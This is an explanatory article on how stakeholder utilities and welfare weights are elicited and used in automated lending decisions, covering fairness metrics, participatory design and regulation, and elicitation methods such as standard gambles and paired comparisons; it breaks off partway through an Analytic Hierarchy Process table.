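# Eliciting Stakeholder Utilities for Automated Decisions: Participation, Contested Values and Sensitivity Analysis

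## What a decision rule maximises, and for whom

An automated decision rule turns a prediction about a person into a decision about that person. A bank lends when a model's estimate of the chance of repayment is above some threshold. A hospital ranks patients by how much a treatment is expected to help them, and a national score ranks US patients waiting for a donated lung. Every such rule rests on judgements about how much the possible outcomes matter, and to whom. The lending rule, for example, depends on how bad a default is for the bank, how bad it is for the borrower, and how to weigh one against the other. If the rule is to aim at fair outcomes, somebody has to put numbers on those judgements.

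In economics, a utility is a number for how good or bad a result is for someone. Elicitation means obtaining people's utilities through questions or choices. The people who might be asked are the stakeholders, who include everyone the decision rule affects and everyone who operates or oversees it. The numbers can be wrong, and informed people can still disagree about them after all measurement errors are corrected. Understanding why either problem matters requires knowing how a decision rule uses the numbers.

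### Prediction, decision and utility

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model makes a prediction, a policy converts the prediction into a decision, and the decision, together with what happens afterwards, produces gains and losses. Much work on fairness in machine learning considers only the predictions and compares their error rates. But even a flawless prediction does not determine the decision. Two lenders could agree that an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying and still decide differently, because a default costs one of them more.

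Decision-maker utility is a number for how good or bad a result is for the organisation that makes the decision. Decision-subject utility is the equivalent number for the person the decision is about. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) defines decision-subject utility as the benefit or harm that someone derives from receiving a certain decision. This definition covers only what the decision adds or takes away, not how well off the person is overall. The unit depends on the setting and may be, for example, money or health.

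A yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome gives four cases to value. A lender can approve an applicant who repays, approve one who defaults, refuse one who would have repaid, or refuse one who would have defaulted. Each party therefore needs a table of four numbers. Together with the predictions, these tables determine each party's expected utility from approving or refusing.

### A lender and an applicant

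Suppose a lender gains 1 if a borrower repays, loses 4 if the borrower defaults, and gets 0 if it refuses the loan, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, to the lender on average. This is positive when p exceeds the break-even point of 0.80. Gupta and colleagues give a general formula for calculating the threshold from any four outcome values, and this example sets both refusal values to zero.

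The applicant gains 5 from a loan they repay, loses b if they default, and gets 0 if refused. If the probability of repayment is p, the loan is worth 5p − b(1 − p) to the applicant on average, so the applicant breaks even when p is b/(5 + b). That is 0.50 when b is 5 and 0.75 when b is 15.

Now let λ be the weight on the applicant's utility relative to the lender's. A rule that maximises the lender's utility plus λ times the applicant's approves a loan when

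p ≥ (4 + λb) / (5 + λ(5 + b)).

| Weight on the applicant (λ) | Threshold if default costs the applicant 5 | Threshold if default costs the applicant 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| very large | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.75 |

An applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender expects to lose 0.5 on the loan. If b, the harm of default to the applicant, is 5, the applicant expects to gain 2, the sum at λ = 1 is +1.5, and the rule approves. If b is 15, the applicant expects to lose 1, the sum is −1.5, and the rule refuses. With the same prediction, lender and weight, the decision depends on b, which repayment records do not contain.

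Using λ to give applicants more weight does not always lead to more loans. At b = 20, the two break-even points coincide at 0.80, so λ makes no difference. When b is above 20, giving weight to applicants raises the threshold above the one the lender would choose for itself, because some loans that are profitable for the lender hurt borrowers on average.

The sum also requires a common unit. The lender's 1 might be a thousand euros of profit, while the applicant's 5 might come from a survey about how much a loan would improve life. Adding them assumes that one unit on the first scale is worth one unit on the second. If an analyst records the same applicant utilities on a scale with twice as many points, so that +5 becomes +10 and −5 becomes −10, and leaves λ at 1, the threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.56, as it would if λ had doubled. λ therefore has meaning only relative to the scale on which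 the analyst recorded the utilities, and people cannot meaningfully choose either one unless the other is fixed.

### Welfare functions, weights and inequality aversion

The weighted sum above is a small welfare function, a formula that combines many people's utilities into one score for a policy. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write the general version as a sum over everyone affected, multiplying each person's utility by a welfare weight, which is how much a unit of that person's or group's utility counts. The weights add up to 1. Equal weights give what economists call a Benthamite function, after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Putting all the weight on whoever is worst off gives a Rawlsian function, after the political philosopher John Rawls.

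Much lies between those two, and a single parameter can cover it. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a family known as alpha fairness, which scores a policy by the sum of

u^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over everyone's utility u, or by the sum of log u when α is 1. The parameter α is the inequality aversion: how strongly the function favours gains to the worse off. At α = 0 the score is simply total utility, and as α grows without limit it becomes the Rawlsian function. The value α = 1 has a name of its own, proportional fairness, and engineers who divide up capacity in telecommunications networks use it widely.

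Suppose one person has utility 1 and another has utility 4, and a policy can raise the first by 1 or the second by 2. With inequality aversion α = 0, the larger gain wins. At α = 0.5 it still wins narrowly, adding 0.90 to social welfare against 0.83 for the smaller gain. At α = 1 the smaller gain, to the worse-off person, wins by 0.69 to 0.41. Inequality aversion gives priority to people according to how badly off they are, whereas a welfare weight depends on who they are, such as an applicant or a lender.

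An inequality-averse function also needs utilities with a meaningful zero, as well as a common unit. Alpha fairness works only with positive utilities, and Chen and colleagues note that one can meet this condition by adding a constant to everybody's utility. Such a constant doesn't affect which option a plain weighted sum ranks highest, but it can reverse the ranking under alpha fairness. Adding 10 to both people's utilities in the example means that, at α = 1, the function ranks the gain to the richer person higher (0.13 against 0.09), because the two look almost equally well off when both utilities are far above zero.

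### Why equal approval rates are something else

Most fairness checks on automated decisions compare rates between groups and don't use utilities. Demographic parity holds when the lender approves the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity holds when it approves the same share of those in each group who would repay. Predictive rate parity holds when the same share of approved applicants in each group goes on to repay. Chen and colleagues object to relying on such measures because they leave out how approval or refusal affects people, and because they often conflict with one another and provide no basis for choosing between them.

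The lending example illustrates the first objection. Suppose two groups have identical repayment chances. Members of the first group have savings and lose 5 if they default, while members of the second have no savings and lose 15. A single threshold of 0.65 gives both groups the same approval rate, which satisfies demographic parity. Yet approval leaves everyone in the second group with a repayment chance between 0.65 and 0.75 worse off on average. With λ at 1, the welfare-maximising thresholds are 0.60 for the first group and 0.76 for the second. This result is a reason for caution, because it means giving fewer loans to the people without savings, for the sake of their own welfare, based on an estimate of their loss from default that somebody else may have made.

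One can also start from a familiar metric and ask which utilities would make it a welfare judgement. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) does this with tables of applicant costs. If every refusal costs the applicant the same amount and every approval costs nothing, then equalising average cost between groups is demographic parity. If a refusal costs something only when the applicant would have repaid, the result is a variant of equality of opportunity. Neither table includes any harm from default, so using either metric as a full account of applicants' welfare means setting b to zero in the lending example.

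Chen and colleagues compared equal selection rates with the welfare-maximising policy in a model with a limited number of places and a protected group that starts from a lower baseline. The best policy ranks everyone by how much their selection would add to welfare and fills the places from the top. In one scenario, members of the protected group also gain somewhat less from selection. With 60 per cent of the population selected, equal rates are optimal at α = 0.833, and any stronger aversion to inequality, including proportional fairness, calls for a higher rate in the protected group. In another scenario, selection harms a third of the protected group, as when a failed mortgage ends in eviction. With 80 per cent selected, no value of α makes equal rates optimal. Chen and colleagues chose stylised distributions, so the exact figures matter little, but the results show that parity can select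 too few members of the protected group to maximise welfare in one setting and too many in another.

Hu and Chen found that tightening a fairness constraint on a standard type of classifier sometimes leaves both groups with fewer favourable decisions. They measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive a favourable classification. By this measure, a designer who always prefers the classifier with the smaller disparity will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for both groups.

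### How welfare entered the study of algorithmic fairness

Economists have long used welfare functions, but research on automated decisions took them up only around 2018. That spring, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) published a lending model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. As in the example above, the model counts outcomes for both parties. Repayment earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's credit score, while default causes the bank a loss and lowers the score. They showed that requiring equal approval rates can lower the average credit score of the group the requirement is meant to protect, by extending loans to people who will probably default. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximised profit never caused such a decline. Similarly, in the running example, every applicant whom the lender finds profitable also gains on average as long as b is below 20.

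Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, brought the welfare function itself into model training. They start from Rawls's thought experiment of choosing between social arrangements without knowing which place in them one will occupy. Applied to prediction, this means choosing between models as if one will be among the people judged but does not know which person. They compare a model that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cares only about equality picks the first, but behind the veil the second looks much better, since its worst place is only 0.02 lower and its average is 1.0. To reflect this, they raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and average the results, so that extra benefit counts for less the more a person already has. (Their exponent is also written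 α, but it equals one minus the inequality aversion, which is what α stood for above.) They then trained models to minimise prediction error while keeping that average at or above a set minimum.

The weak point is the measure of benefit. Heidari and colleagues assume that it reflects how far a person's predicted outcome exceeds the deserved one, so people benefit most when they receive a favourable prediction they do not merit. That is plausible enough for salaries, but in lending such a person is a borrower who gets a loan and defaults, which the running example scores at −b.

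In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) started from a classifier's decisions and asked which welfare weights would make those decisions optimal. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, they proved that, under their assumptions about utility, such weights exist for any classifier that minimises prediction error. So a designer who uses such a classifier acts as if some people's welfare counted for more than others', even without mentioning welfare.

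Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, generalised the approach into a procedure for designing systems. The designer specifies the task, stakeholders, goals and constraints, chooses the utility and welfare functions, and then uses optimisation software to solve the resulting problem. In one version, the model first learns to predict as accurately as it can, and a separate step then picks the decisions that maximise welfare given those predictions. In their mortgage example, they suggest setting an applicant's utility to the probability of repayment multiplied by the size of the loan. This gives a default zero utility, no worse than a refusal, although they observe that defaults are devastating to home buyers. With b at 0 and λ at 1, the threshold in the running example drops to 0.40.

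### The framework of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues combined these pieces into a framework with three parties. The decision maker and the decision subjects each have a utility table, while a social planner, who stands for a regulator, considers only how average utility compares across groups. An egalitarian planner's score is the sum of the differences between the groups' averages, and smaller is better. A Rawlsian planner's score is the average of the worst-off group, and larger is better. Suppose two groups have averages of 3 and 1. Lowering the first group's average to 1 reduces the egalitarian score from 2 to 0, the best possible, but leaves the Rawlsian score at 1. Raising the averages to 5 and 2 instead improves the Rawlsian score from 1 to 2 but worsens the egalitarian score from 2 to 3.

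The lender's utility stays outside the planner's score, so nobody has to fix a λ in advance. The analyst computes a large number of candidate rules, records the lender's utility and the planner's score for each, and throws out every rule that another one beats on one count without losing on the other. What remains is the Pareto front, the set of rules on which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Stakeholders look at that set and then choose, hence the paper's title. The choice still expresses a relative weight, but people make it with the consequences in view. (The candidates also include rules that randomise near the threshold.)

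Valdrighi and colleagues tried this on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications, with women and men as the two groups and a separate threshold allowed for each. Under the Rawlsian aim, the lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility. Reaching zero unfairness on the egalitarian measure left it with less than 75 per cent. This fits how the two functions work, since closing a gap entirely may require the lender to refuse good applicants in the better-off group, while lifting the worse-off group does not. They also prove a version of this for applicants who never lose by being approved. In that case, more weight on Rawlsian fairness never lowers any group's approval rate, while more weight on egalitarian fairness can. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because zero unfairness is the end of the egalitarian scale, while the 98 per cent comes with no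 stated level of welfare for the worse-off group. The predictions used were also rough. They came from a small neural network that was right 98 per cent of the time on its training data but 72 per cent on new cases.

A trade-off of this kind holds for the population on which the analyst measures it, and lending changes that population. Valdrighi and colleagues extended the framework to borrowers who apply again with a higher score after repaying or a lower one after defaulting. In simulations on US credit-score data, with a lender whose costs arise only from the loans it makes, rules that gave fairness a small weight were worse for both the lender and the applicants than some fairer rule. They warn that a lender who counts accuracy instead can gain because defaults have made some borrowers so plainly uncreditworthy that refusing them is an easy decision.

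All of these results depend on utility tables that the authors wrote themselves. For German Credit, Gupta and colleagues gave applicants +10 for repaying a loan, −5 for defaulting, −1 for being refused when they would have repaid, and 0 for being refused when they would not have. They took those values from Hertweck and colleagues, who had recommended that stakeholders and experts settle such numbers in dialogue. For a highly simplified example, however, Hertweck and colleagues assigned the values themselves, with a sentence or two of reasoning for each. The values imply that a loan is good for any applicant with more than a 31 per cent chance of repaying.

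*First-See-Then-Design* altered the lender's table it took from Hertweck and colleagues. They counted a default as a loss of the whole loan and set interest at 10 per cent, so the bank's break-even repayment probability was 91 per cent. The appendix to *First-See-Then-Design* sets the loss at one hundredth of the loan. At 10 per cent interest over one year, that would put the break-even probability at about 9 per cent. The lender would then want to lend to nearly everybody, so it unsurprisingly gives up little by helping the worse-off group.

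Gupta and colleagues did not get any of their constants from borrowers, banks or regulators. They say the constants are illustrative and that their qualitative findings do not depend on the exact values. They also grant that utilities "may be contested or imperfectly estimated", so they call for participatory design and sensitivity analysis.

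## Who is asked, and who has the final say

Researchers who call for stakeholders to supply utilities have mostly written the utility tables themselves. Involving stakeholders requires deciding whom to ask and what to ask them, because a participant can report how an outcome affects them, judge how benefits and harms should be distributed among other people, or have a say in whether the rule goes into use.

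In the lending example, a borrower who has defaulted can describe how the default affected them, which helps to estimate b, the harm of default. Anyone can have a view on λ, the weight on the applicant's utility relative to the lender's. But knowing a great deal about b or λ doesn't give anyone the power to stop the lender from using a threshold of 0.65.

Questions that combine factual beliefs with value judgements produce answers that are hard to use. Suppose a survey asks what chance of repayment should be enough to get a loan, and a student and a debt adviser both answer 60 per cent, for different reasons. The student thinks default costs the borrower nothing and that applicants should count a third as much as the lender. The debt adviser thinks default costs the borrower 5 and that the two sides should count equally. If the student then learns that default does cost 5, the student's threshold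 rises to 68 per cent, while the adviser's does not change. An analyst who had recorded only the two original thresholds would have concluded that the two agreed.

### What each party can supply

| | How outcomes affect them | How to share benefits among others | Authority over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and borrowers | First-hand knowledge of what a loan, a refusal or a default does to them | A view, with a stake in the answer | Only if the lender or the law grants it |
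| Loan officers | Effects on their own work, and second-hand knowledge of borrowers | A view informed by many cases | Often some discretion over single cases |
| The lender | Its own profit and loss (the 1 and the −4) | A view, with a stake in the answer | Holds it by default |
| The regulator | Little of its own, but it can demand evidence | Can set weights if the law allows | Can approve or forbid, within its legal powers |
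| The general public | Mostly indirect effects, such as the cost of bank failures | Many views, mostly from people without a direct stake | Through elections, or a vote if someone holds one |

Whom to recruit depends on which number is missing. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) contrasts deliberation theory, which selects participants at random to represent the range of views in a population, with participatory design, which often seeks out marginalised people. A random sample of the public is a reasonable source for λ but a poor one for b, because it may include hardly anyone who has defaulted without savings. For b, it makes more sense to seek those people out, since their value might be 15 instead of 5.

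People with first-hand knowledge may still not answer candidly. Suppose each applicant in a group has a 55 per cent chance of repaying and would lose 5 by defaulting. On average they would gain 0.5 from a loan, but a rule with λ at 1 refuses them because its threshold is 0.60. If they all claimed they would lose only 3 by defaulting, the threshold would drop to 0.54 and they would get their loans.

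People also change which question they are answering partway through. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had asked participants to compare pairs of options for allocating resources. A participant might start out wanting resources nearby and then, some comparisons later, wonder whether poverty and income should matter more. By the end, many had quite different priorities. That may well be an improvement, but a model fitted to all the answers blends early reports of self-interest with later judgements about fairness.

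### From consultation to a veto

Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, from workplace design to the mathematics of voting, and sorted participation into four modes. Designers can consult stakeholders, for instance by asking them to rank policies. They can include stakeholders in a discussion of options that the designers fixed beforehand. They can collaborate with stakeholders to create new candidate designs, which is roughly what people call co-design. Or stakeholders can own the process, shaping the procedure as well as deciding the result.

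A lender that consults borrowers might ask them to rank thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. If it includes them, they can also hear the arguments and question the credit team before choosing. In co-design, they could propose an option that was not on the list, such as a repayment holiday for borrowers who lose their jobs. Such a proposal changes b, the harm of default, instead of measuring it. If the holiday cut b from 15 to 5, the welfare-maximising threshold at λ = 1 would fall from 0.76 to 0.60, ignoring the holiday's cost to the lender.

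Binding power does not rise steadily along this scale. A borrowers' panel with a veto can block a threshold without being able to propose one. In a binding vote between 0.78 and 0.80, borrowers make the final choice, but the lender has already settled most of the question by limiting them to those two options. Some design scholars call it pseudo-participation when people may only select or evaluate choices that others have defined. Judging how much power participants had therefore requires knowing which options were open to them as well as whether the result was binding.

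Delgado and colleagues do not present ownership as the right goal for every project, and the lending example supports them. A well-run survey can establish how much default harms borrowers without giving them a vote. Consultation is harder to defend as a way of settling λ. No respondent knows the correct value better than the others, so whoever reduces their answers to one weight is making a choice that the respondents might reject.

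### What AI projects do in practice

Delgado and colleagues applied their scheme to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most of the projects only consulted people. Stakeholders helped shape the user interface in all 80. Only 8 let them give input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision threshold, which is where utilities enter a decision rule. No project let them rule out AI as a solution, although people sometimes want to. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients opposed the city's fraud-detection model altogether.

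Contact with participants was usually brief. In 68 of the 80 projects, researchers elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and in 57 of those they did so just once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Only 3 projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

These figures probably make AI development as a whole look more participatory than it is, since the sample contains only projects that set out to be participatory. But the sample comes from computing publications, so it may miss work that public agencies and charities did not publish there.

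The interviewees mostly wanted to do more. They blamed deadlines, funding, performance targets and, in one public-sector case, the law, which did not let the children affected by the system make decisions for themselves. The researcher who ran the paired comparisons started with the people who were easiest to contact and later regretted leaving out the groups the project was supposed to benefit. This researcher also found stakeholders "bad at coming up with mental models of what they value".

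Under such pressure, many teams turned to proxies. Some asked people who worked with the affected group or resembled it, and in one project teachers stood in for children. Others relied on user researchers to relay messages between stakeholders and engineers. A third tactic was to train a model on stakeholders' choices and have it vote in their place. A bank that asked employees from poor families to estimate b would be using the first kind of proxy. These employees might catch mistakes their colleagues would miss, but they now have salaries, so their estimate of what default costs someone without savings rests on memory. A trained model reflects what people preferred on the day they answered, even if their preferences have since changed.

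Later work gives little reason to think this has changed much. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that repeated contact with participants shaped the system in a few projects, but that most participatory efforts remain limited in scope. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and 10 interviews about commercial projects, and reports in its subtitle "disconnects between guidance and current practice".

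### Extractive and cosmetic participation

A stronger criticism is that participation can leave people worse off, or serve mainly to make a finished decision look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes all the labour that machine learning already takes from people, such as labelling images or solving CAPTCHAs, much of it without consent, acknowledgement or pay. Consultation is short-term, and designers may ignore what they hear. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can easily manage it.

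Birhane and colleagues recount in *Power to the People?* (2022) how large US corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the approach did not have to benefit participants and was very unlikely to empower them. Birhane and colleagues also describe a "passive" form of participation, in which a company harvests data from people who happen to use social media, and link it to surveillance and privacy violations.

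Opinion is divided on whether supplying data counts as participation. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports that interviewees who work on participatory AI cited data contribution and content moderation as forms of participation. The paper accepts that they can be, but notes that on this definition almost everyone who uses the internet takes part. Borrowers are in much the same position as those users, because their repayment histories train the model that predicts p, the chance of repayment. On the broad definition, every past borrower has already participated, even though nobody has asked any of them about b or λ. That definition is useless for setting utilities, because it does not distinguish a borrower who influenced the threshold from one who only repaid a loan.

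Delgado and colleagues argue that a little participation is not always better than none. It can harm the participants, reinforce existing power differences within a community, or use up the opportunity for something more meaningful. Some practitioners disagree, including one who told Delgado and colleagues that by "participatory" he often meant two hours, which he still thought was better than nothing.

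The two-hour defence is more persuasive for some inputs than for others. Suppose a lender has assumed that b is 5, then spends two hours with people who have defaulted and concludes that 15 is closer to the truth. It will now refuse the applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If the new estimate is right, the loan would on average have done that applicant harm, so even a thin consultation has produced a real gain. But the lender could not use those two hours to claim that borrowers had agreed to the rule, and the gain would not excuse failing to pay people for their time. Sloane and colleagues' recommendations include such payment, a chance to opt out and consultations designed for the particular setting.

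Their point about setting applies to utility tables. Software companies make money by selling one product in many markets, but a consultation reflects the place where it was held. A value of b elicited from borrowers in a country with generous bankruptcy laws could be far too low in a country where a family that defaults can lose its home.

To judge whether a consultation had real influence, an outsider needs to know whether different answers would have led to a different rule. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory projects from public documents, therefore records whether input changed decisions separately from whether a consultation took place. One typical difficulty it lists is that the documents describe such influence in narrative form. A lender could easily provide better evidence by showing its utility table and threshold from before the consultation next to those from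 after it.

### What regulators can do

A regulator can require the lender to consult borrowers and leave the other decisions to the lender. It can set some of the values itself, as governments do when they publish official welfare weights for judging public spending. It can require the lender to get its approval before using the rule. It can also overrule a result others have reached, as happened to the committee that drew up weights for allocating donated lungs in the United States.

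Requiring consultation is the mildest of these powers, and the requirement is the easiest to meet on paper. Sloane and colleagues describe cities that made participation workshops a condition of building permits, where the workshops can become performances whose results the experts ignore. A regulator could guard against this by asking how participants' answers were used in the utility table. If the regulator sets the values itself, it avoids this problem but has to defend its own λ.

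The distinction between kinds of input matters most when a regulator overrules the people it consulted. If borrowers report that default costs them 15 and the regulator uses 5, it is disputing a fact about their lives and ought to have better evidence than they do. If a citizens' panel wants λ at 2 and the regulator chooses 1, evidence will not settle the disagreement, so the regulator needs a mandate to make that choice and owes the panel an explanation.

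### What the law requires in late 2026

Four official instruments deal with consultation on automated decisions: the EU AI Act, a US memorandum to federal agencies, a Council of Europe method and a Canadian directive. None of them requires anyone to elicit utilities or welfare weights.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and certain companies to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers private lenders because the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains for the leasing industry. The lender has to describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It does not have to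 consult those groups, although Recital 96, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

Lenders do not have to do even this until 2 December 2027, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, is glad that the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But deployers may cross-refer to the assessment that data protection law already requires, and EDRi worries that this could narrow the exercise to data protection risks. In the lending example, that would leave out b, since a ruinous default can follow from a lawful use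 of data.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies using high-impact AI. These included consulting end users and the public where appropriate and taking account of their feedback. The memorandum did not cover private lenders, and the feedback need not contain any numbers.

In its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, sets out how to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In its stakeholder process, a team identifies who is at risk, reflects on how its own background limits its view, sets objectives, picks a method and carries it out. The document has no legal force, and the authorities or the project team decide whether and how to run the process. The supporting materials for the process were still awaiting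 adoption when the document appeared in April 2026.

HUDERIA nevertheless comes close to eliciting utilities. Teams rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far it can be reversed, and how probable it is. They also consider whether some people would suffer the same harm more acutely than others, which is the question of whether b is 5 or 15. They may combine the ratings with a formula or in words. But HUDERIA has no common scale for benefits and harms, and it does not require teams to get the ratings from the people who would bear the harm.

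Canada's directive requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a version with 65 questions on risk and 41 on what the department has done to reduce it. The 41 questions carry 75 points, 10 of which come from four questions about consultation, including who took part and at what stage. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 75 points has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent. It could score nothing on consultation and still qualify, because the other 65 points are 87 per cent of the total.

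Officials estimate harm when they answer the risk questions, and they must choose the lowest-scoring option where they do not know an answer, so a harm that nobody has measured is scored as a small one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes a further question about the impact on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, with four answers from little or none to very high. In lending, this question would combine the borrower who defaults and the refused applicant who would have repaid in a single rating, although the decision rule needs a separate value for each.

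Canada has stricter rules about who must approve a system. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires outside experts to review all but the lowest-risk systems. A department's most senior official must approve a system at the third of four impact levels, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve one at the fourth. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping both approvals. Departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The 2023 text contains no matching duty to consult the people the system will make decisions about.

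## Asking people how much outcomes matter

A lender that consults its borrowers has to turn what they know into numbers. Hardly anyone thinks about their finances on a scale where a repaid loan is worth 5, so the lender can't simply ask for b, the harm of default on that scale. In elicitation methods, the lender asks for something easier, usually a choice, and then works out which numbers would explain the answer. That calculation always relies on an assumption about how people choose, so an error in that assumption makes the numbers wrong.

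### Gambles, years and swings

The standard gamble comes from expected utility theory, and health economists often use it to value states of health. An interviewer offers a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, then changes the odds until the person finds the two options equally good.

For a loan applicant, the certain result is a refusal, worth 0. The gamble is a loan that the applicant repays with chance q, gaining 5, and otherwise defaults on, losing b. If the applicant is indifferent, 5q − b(1 − q) = 0, so

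b = 5q / (1 − q).

An applicant who is indifferent at q = 0.50 has b = 5, and one indifferent at q = 0.75 has b = 15. These values of q are the applicants' break-even points, so the method reverses the earlier lending calculation.

To find q, the interviewer can start at 0.50, go up to 0.75 if the applicant turns the loan down or down to 0.25 if they take it, and keep halving the range. Five answers narrow q to a range of about 3 percentage points. If that range starts at 0.50, b is between 5 and 5.7, but if it starts at 0.75, b could be anywhere from 15 to 17.9. Even so, when λ, the weight on the applicant relative to the lender, is 1, raising b from 15 to 17.9 only moves the approval threshold from 0.76 to 0.78.

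The formula assumes that people weigh each result by its true probability. An applicant who treats a 25 per cent chance of default as 35 per cent will stop at q = 0.75 even though their b is only about 9. People who dislike risk also hold out for better odds, and the formula counts this dislike as extra harm from default. Health economists often see this as a flaw, because they want to measure how bad an illness is, whether or not a gamble led to it. It is easier to defend in lending, because a loan is a gamble and an applicant who dislikes risk gets less out of it.

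The gamble also compares default only with the same person's gain from a repaid loan. It can show that default is three times as bad for someone as repayment is good, but not how much weight that person should get relative to the lender, so it doesn't determine λ.

The time trade-off method does not use probabilities. In medicine, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some illness. An answer of seven gives the illness a value of 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In lending, an interviewer might ask borrowers how many years of enjoying what the loan paid for would make up for one year of living with a default. If they say three, and the benefit and the harm last equally long, b is 15. The calculation assumes that every year counts the same, but a parent who needs the money while their children are small might disagree.

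Swing weighting suits people who are judging whole policies. Suppose a new lending policy could cut the default rate from 8 to 4 per cent, raise approvals from 50 to 70 per cent of applicants, and raise the lender's yearly profit from 1.0 to 1.2 million euros. A participant imagines all three at their worst level and gives 100 points to the improvement they would make first. Suppose they pick the default rate and give 60 points to the rise in approvals and 40 to the rise in profit. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

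Those weights hold only for those ranges. If the policy could cut defaults only to 6 per cent, a participant who values every percentage point equally should give that improvement 50 points, and its weight would drop to 0.33. If someone gives defaults the most points whatever the range, they are expressing a general concern about default, which cannot serve as a weight.

### Choosing between pairs

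People who struggle with odds or points can often say which of two things they prefer. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) notes that analysts often favour these paired comparisons over questions about how strongly someone prefers one option, because people make fewer errors with comparisons. Surveys typically stop after about ten comparisons to avoid tiring respondents.

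The logistic choice model is a standard way to turn the choices into weights. It gives each option a utility U, which is a weighted sum of the option's features, and sets the probability that someone picks A over B at

1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)).

The probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent when the two options have equal utility, 73 per cent when A's utility is higher by 1, and 88 per cent when it is higher by 2. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but they become less likely as the gap in utility grows.

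Suppose a lender asks 100 people to compare lending policies. Let r be the weight on one more repaid loan and d the weight against one more default. In the first question, policy A leads to three more repaid loans and one more default than policy B. The respondents split evenly, so 3r − d = 0. In the second question, A leads to five more repaid loans and one more default than B, and 73 per cent choose A, so 5r − d = 1. Solving the two equations gives r = 0.5 and d = 1.5. A default therefore counts three times as much as a repaid loan, which makes b equal to 15.

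When there are more questions than weights, usually no set of weights matches every answer exactly. Software then searches for the weights that make the observed answers most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

The decision rule depends only on the ratio of the weights. If the respondents had answered more carelessly and only 62 per cent had chosen A in the second question, the weights would have been about 0.25 and 0.75, and b would still be 15. But the ratio is imprecise when the sample is small. If 60 per cent instead of 50 had chosen A in the first question, which can happen by chance with 100 respondents, b would have been 8.

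Paired comparisons can also estimate λ if the policies differ in what the lender earns. Suppose respondents split evenly between one more repaid loan, worth 5 units to the borrower, and 5 more units of profit for the lender. Then a unit counts the same for the borrower and the lender, so λ is 1. But unless respondents have defaulted on a loan, the same survey's estimate of b is their guess about how default affects other people.

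The simple version of the model assumes that everyone shares the same weights. If responses split evenly, the fitted weights would be the same whether everyone cares equally about access to credit and avoiding default, or half the respondents care only about access and the other half only about avoiding default.

### Ratios and the Analytic Hierarchy Process

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, participants say how many times as important one criterion is as another, normally on a scale from 1 to 9. The US transplant network has used the method to help set weights for allocating organs.

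Suppose a member of a borrowers' panel says that protecting people from default is twice as important as access to credit and six times as important as the lender's profit, and that access is three times as important as profit. These three ratios go in the upper right of a matrix, and their reciprocals go in the lower left.

| | Protection | Access | Profit |
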